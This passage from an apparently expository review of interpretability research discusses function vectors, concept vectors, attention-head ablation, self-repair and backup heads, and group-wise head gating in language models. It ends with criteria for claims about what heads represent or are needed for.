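They averaged this effect over tasks and prompts and kept the ten heads, out of 448, with the highest averages. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task, $v_t=\sum_h\bar a_h^{\,t}$.

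Adding the function vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J made the model perform the task without any examples. Average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. The test used only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when given examples. Adding the same vectors in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later components have to process them.

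Function vectors contain something about the task beyond the words they make most likely. Decoding the vector for capital cities through the unembedding gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether function vectors only promote suitable answers, Todd and colleagues constructed other vectors that gave the same top 100 words with almost the same probabilities. These worked much less well, with accuracy of 58 per cent instead of 83 for capitals and 5 instead of 48 for antonyms.

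### Concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors represent a task in general or only in a particular format. They used seven relations, such as antonym, synonym, and cause and effect. Each appeared in open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not on the format. If $a_h^i$ is a head's output on prompt $i$, its concept score is

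$$\mathrm{concept}(h)=\rho\big(\cos(a_h^i,a_h^j),\;m_{ij}\big),$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if prompts $i$ and $j$ show the same relation and 0 if they don't, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of prompts. A head scores highly if two antonym prompts produce similar outputs even when one is in French and the other is multiple choice. The summed output of the top heads is a concept vector.

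The two procedures selected almost entirely different heads, though in similar layers. In two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the two lists shared none of their top five heads and at most four of their top twenty.

A head can encode a concept and still have a low concept score. Suppose a head writes $(3,0,1,0)$ for antonyms and $(3,0,-1,0)$ for synonyms in open questions, and $(0,3,0,1)$ and $(0,3,0,-1)$ in multiple-choice ones. Its outputs for antonyms in the two formats have a cosine similarity of 0, while those for antonyms and synonyms in the same format have a similarity of 0.8. The head therefore scores poorly, but a later layer could still tell the relations apart by reading the third coordinate in open questions and the fourth in multiple-choice ones. Real function vectors look somewhat like this. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles across the two formats,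 but within each format the vectors still distinguished the relations.

The difference matters when researchers add the vectors to a new prompt. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B three pairs of English antonyms, then two translations into French, then the word "salty". The model favoured a French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. The table shows which token gained most when they added an antonym vector from each format, with the gain in percentage points:

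| Format that the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with a bracket, so the function vector had carried the format along with the relation.

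However, concept vectors gave smaller gains when the formats matched and had almost no effect on prompts without examples. Patching a single concept head into a shuffled prompt didn't restore the answer, even when the patch came from a different format. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the relation while function-vector heads act on it, or that they might be a backup. Their score favours heads that encode all seven relations, so it would miss a head that encodes only one, such as a colour head.

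### Removing both kinds of head from 17 models

Patching one head shows whether that head alone can restore an answer. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) instead removed heads in groups. The models had to continue an abstract pattern. After three solved examples, a prompt might contain "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", for which the answer is "risk". The researchers ranked the heads of 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, set more and more of the top heads to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

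On average across the models, removing function-vector heads lowered performance by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads. This gap peaked when 12.5 per cent of all heads were removed. For concept heads, it peaked at 20.7 points, with 19.5 per cent removed. For heads whose outputs resembled human brain activity during the same task, it peaked at 12.8 points.

The researchers ranked the function-vector heads by their effect on the correct answer, so a large loss is partly expected. But they ranked the heads on open questions and ablated them on multiple-choice ones, which makes the result less circular. The result for concept heads is more informative. Removing them did more damage than removing random heads in every model, so they do contribute to the answer. Still, 19.5 per cent would be about a thousand heads in Llama 3.1 70B, so we can infer little about any single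 head from the peak.

Llama 3.1 70B also has heads that contribute to the answer but can be removed without losing the concept. These repetition heads attend mainly to repeated items in a pattern, such as the second "hat". They tended to have high concept scores and lay in similar layers to the concept heads, so they could plausibly have been supplying the concept. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 clearest examples, the model's accuracy fell from 70.5 to 65 per cent, but a classifier reading 73 concept heads in later layers still identified which of eight abstract patterns the prompt contained 100 per cent of the time.

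The classifier could easily have missed a partial loss, because it also scored 100 per cent after every other removal tested, including one that lowered the model's score by 15 points. The agreement between the concept heads' outputs on open and multiple-choice questions is a more sensitive measure. It rose slightly without the repetition heads, from 0.401 to 0.427, and fell on average after the control removals. This suggests that the concept heads don't depend on the repetition heads. The repetition heads' own contribution was also small, given that removing only 25 random heads of other kinds lowered the model's score by an average of 3.8 points.

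The 15-point drop came from removing just 130 novelty heads, which attend mainly to the item that occurs only once. The researchers had chosen them from roughly the same layers as the repetition heads. In the main experiment, novelty heads had looked unimportant, because removing the 800 clearest examples from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy only from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50. But the random sets in that experiment matched the number of heads and not their layers, so some of the differences between kinds of head may be due to where in the network they are.

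### How other components compensate

A small loss after an ablation can also mean that other components made up for the missing one. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared each attention layer's direct effect on the top token's score with how much that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt. In most layers the score fell by less than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later ones, which might be expected to make the fall larger. When they ablated layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

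Some of this compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual, and the rest came from MLPs that normally lower the top token's score but lowered it less after the ablation. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches components off. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

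Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the measurement to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. But the amount varied greatly from token to token, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

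Part of the effect is a by-product of normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, so normalisation divides it by a smaller number and the remaining scores grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then in the simplest case

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\mathrm{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

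For a token with a score of 15, a head that adds 0.5 and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02, the change is $0.3-0.51=-0.21$. A 2 per cent change in scale therefore offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they call this only a rough guide.

### Counterweights and backups

The rest of the compensation could happen in two ways, which lead to different conclusions about the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. A neuron may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head, and stopped when the head was removed. In that case, 0.3 is a fair measure of the head's net contribution. Alternatively, a backup head may have started adding 0.7 only after the removal. The first head was then responsible for the full point, and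 the ablation understates its role.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the first explanation. They studied four models as they judged whether statements were true. Instead of simply removing the signal that carried the verdict, they varied its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). A backup that switches on should contribute nothing extra until the signal becomes weak enough. But most of the contributions $E$ changed steadily with the signal, along a line

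$$E(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}+\gamma\lambda .$$

This was true of 68 of the 81 neurons and other directions they tested. In 52 of these, $\gamma$ was negative, so the response to the signal was a counterweight even in the intact model. Seven of ten heads they tested in GPT-2 small's circuit for Mary and John were also counterweights. However, the researchers chose the 81 because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

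The evidence for backups comes from the same circuit, in which backup heads largely make up for missing name movers. According to Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three main name movers together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate removals added together. Gong and colleagues find backups by measuring a head's ablation effect $\mathcal E$ twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set of heads $S$ already removed:

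$$\mathrm{growth}(h)=\mathcal E(h\mid S\text{ removed})-\mathcal E(h).$$

Ranking heads by this growth separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. The paper also proves that a completely dormant backup can look the same as a useless head in the standard per-head measurements of an intact model.

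Counterweights and backups can operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M increased the net contribution of backup heads and almost eliminated the usual suppression of copying. Compensation isn't universal, though. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing from four models a circuit for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. A second search found no strong, compact replacement, but it could have missed a more widely spread one.

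Rushing and Nanda have the impression that models don't compensate for missing previous-token and induction heads. If so, ablation may be more reliable for some early heads than for late ones. But Rushing and Nanda measured compensation only for direct effects, and early heads act mostly through later components, so their results don't settle this.

Ablation can mislead even when no other component compensates for the removed head. It disrupts everything a polysemantic head does at once, and it can make a head look useless when it matters for other inputs. For example, Rushing and Nanda found ordinary text in which the backup name movers copy names without any ablation. Pinier and colleagues tested the novelty heads on eight tasks, including prose and retrieval, and found only limited effects, but they don't rule out a role elsewhere.

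### Scoring heads in groups

Scoring heads one at a time assumes that each head's importance doesn't depend on the others. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* notes that this assumption fails when two heads do the same job, because removing either one looks harmless. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjust all the heads together. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, and train the gates to make the frozen model predict the right answers. They train the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. If a gate stays high both times, the head helps with the task. If it stays low both times, the head interferes. If it is high in the first run and low in the second, the head is irrelevant.

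Nam and colleagues repeated this with ten random seeds in four Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of heads that counted as helpful, as a range across the four models:

| Task | Helpful in every run | Helpful in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5 | 68–73 |
| Common sense | 3–19 | 57–75 |
| Mathematics | 18–38 | 74–81 |

The models seem to contain many sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, so whether the model needs a particular head depends on which others are active. Some of the variation may also come from training the gates, which may not reach the same solution every time. Mathematics has a larger fixed core of heads, perhaps because it involves more steps.

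Nam and colleagues also trained gates to preserve one version of a task while disabling another. They trained one set on five tasks to disable written instructions but preserve learning from examples, then tested it on a sixth task, forming plurals. Accuracy fell from 98 to 0 per cent with instructions, but only to 92 per cent with examples. Gates trained to do the reverse separated the two less well, reducing accuracy to 0 per cent with examples but also to 21 per cent with instructions. Instructions and examples therefore rely on partly different heads. This fits *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which extended function vectors to instructions. Opiełka and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that different prompts lead to different task representations.

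The gates can't show what any head computes. A head might help answer a question about a banana's colour by representing yellow, by finding the word "banana" or by keeping the answer in the right format. It could get the same score in each case.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, start from a concept instead of a task. They take a direction $v_c$ for the concept, for example from a sparse autoencoder, and a set $D$ of prompts that contain it. A head's score is the average similarity between its output and that direction:

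$$\mathrm{score}(h)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}\cos\big(a_h(p),v_c\big).$$

The highest-scoring heads form the concept's module. The method works for any concept that has such a direction and a set of prompts. Su and colleagues used modules of five heads in Gemma 2 2B, which has 208. The heads in the module for French were all in the second half of the network. Reversing the sign of their outputs reduced the share of replies in French from 85 per cent to under 2 per cent on a set of 3,188 French questions.

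The module for San Francisco was less specific. When Su and colleagues reversed its sign, the model included New York, London and Chicago in a list of five cities in California. They suspect that the direction they started from mixes several concepts, in which case the module would mix them too.

The method finds heads that write along a chosen direction, so it would miss an early head that detects French and writes that information along other directions. It also can't distinguish a head that represents the language of a text from one that promotes French words. Reversing the heads' outputs, as in *Head Pursuit*, probably overstates how much the model depends on them.

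### What would justify each claim

"These heads represent yellow" is a claim about the content of their outputs. To support it, a researcher should show that the outputs distinguish yellow things from others across different words, languages and question formats, including questions whose answer isn't a colour. A concept score or a probe can provide this evidence. To test whether later components use that content, the researcher could change only the colour component of the heads' outputs from yellow to red. If the model then completes "A ripe banana has the same colour as a" with "cherry" instead of "lemon", later components are using the heads' outputs as colour information.

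If heads are needed for questions about yellow, the model answers those questions less accurately without them, but their outputs may not represent yellow at all. For example, an early head that joins the pieces of split words might be needed for questions about "chartreuse" without representing any colour. To test whether heads are needed, a researcher should remove them as a group, preferably by replacing their outputs with outputs from other prompts, because using zeros disturbs normalisation more. Accuracy should fall further than it does when the same number of random heads are removed from the same layers. Showing that the heads are needed for colour in particular would also require testing other abilities. If accuracy hardly changes, the researcher should check whether other heads have taken over, and remove those too, before concluding that the original heads normally contribute nothing.
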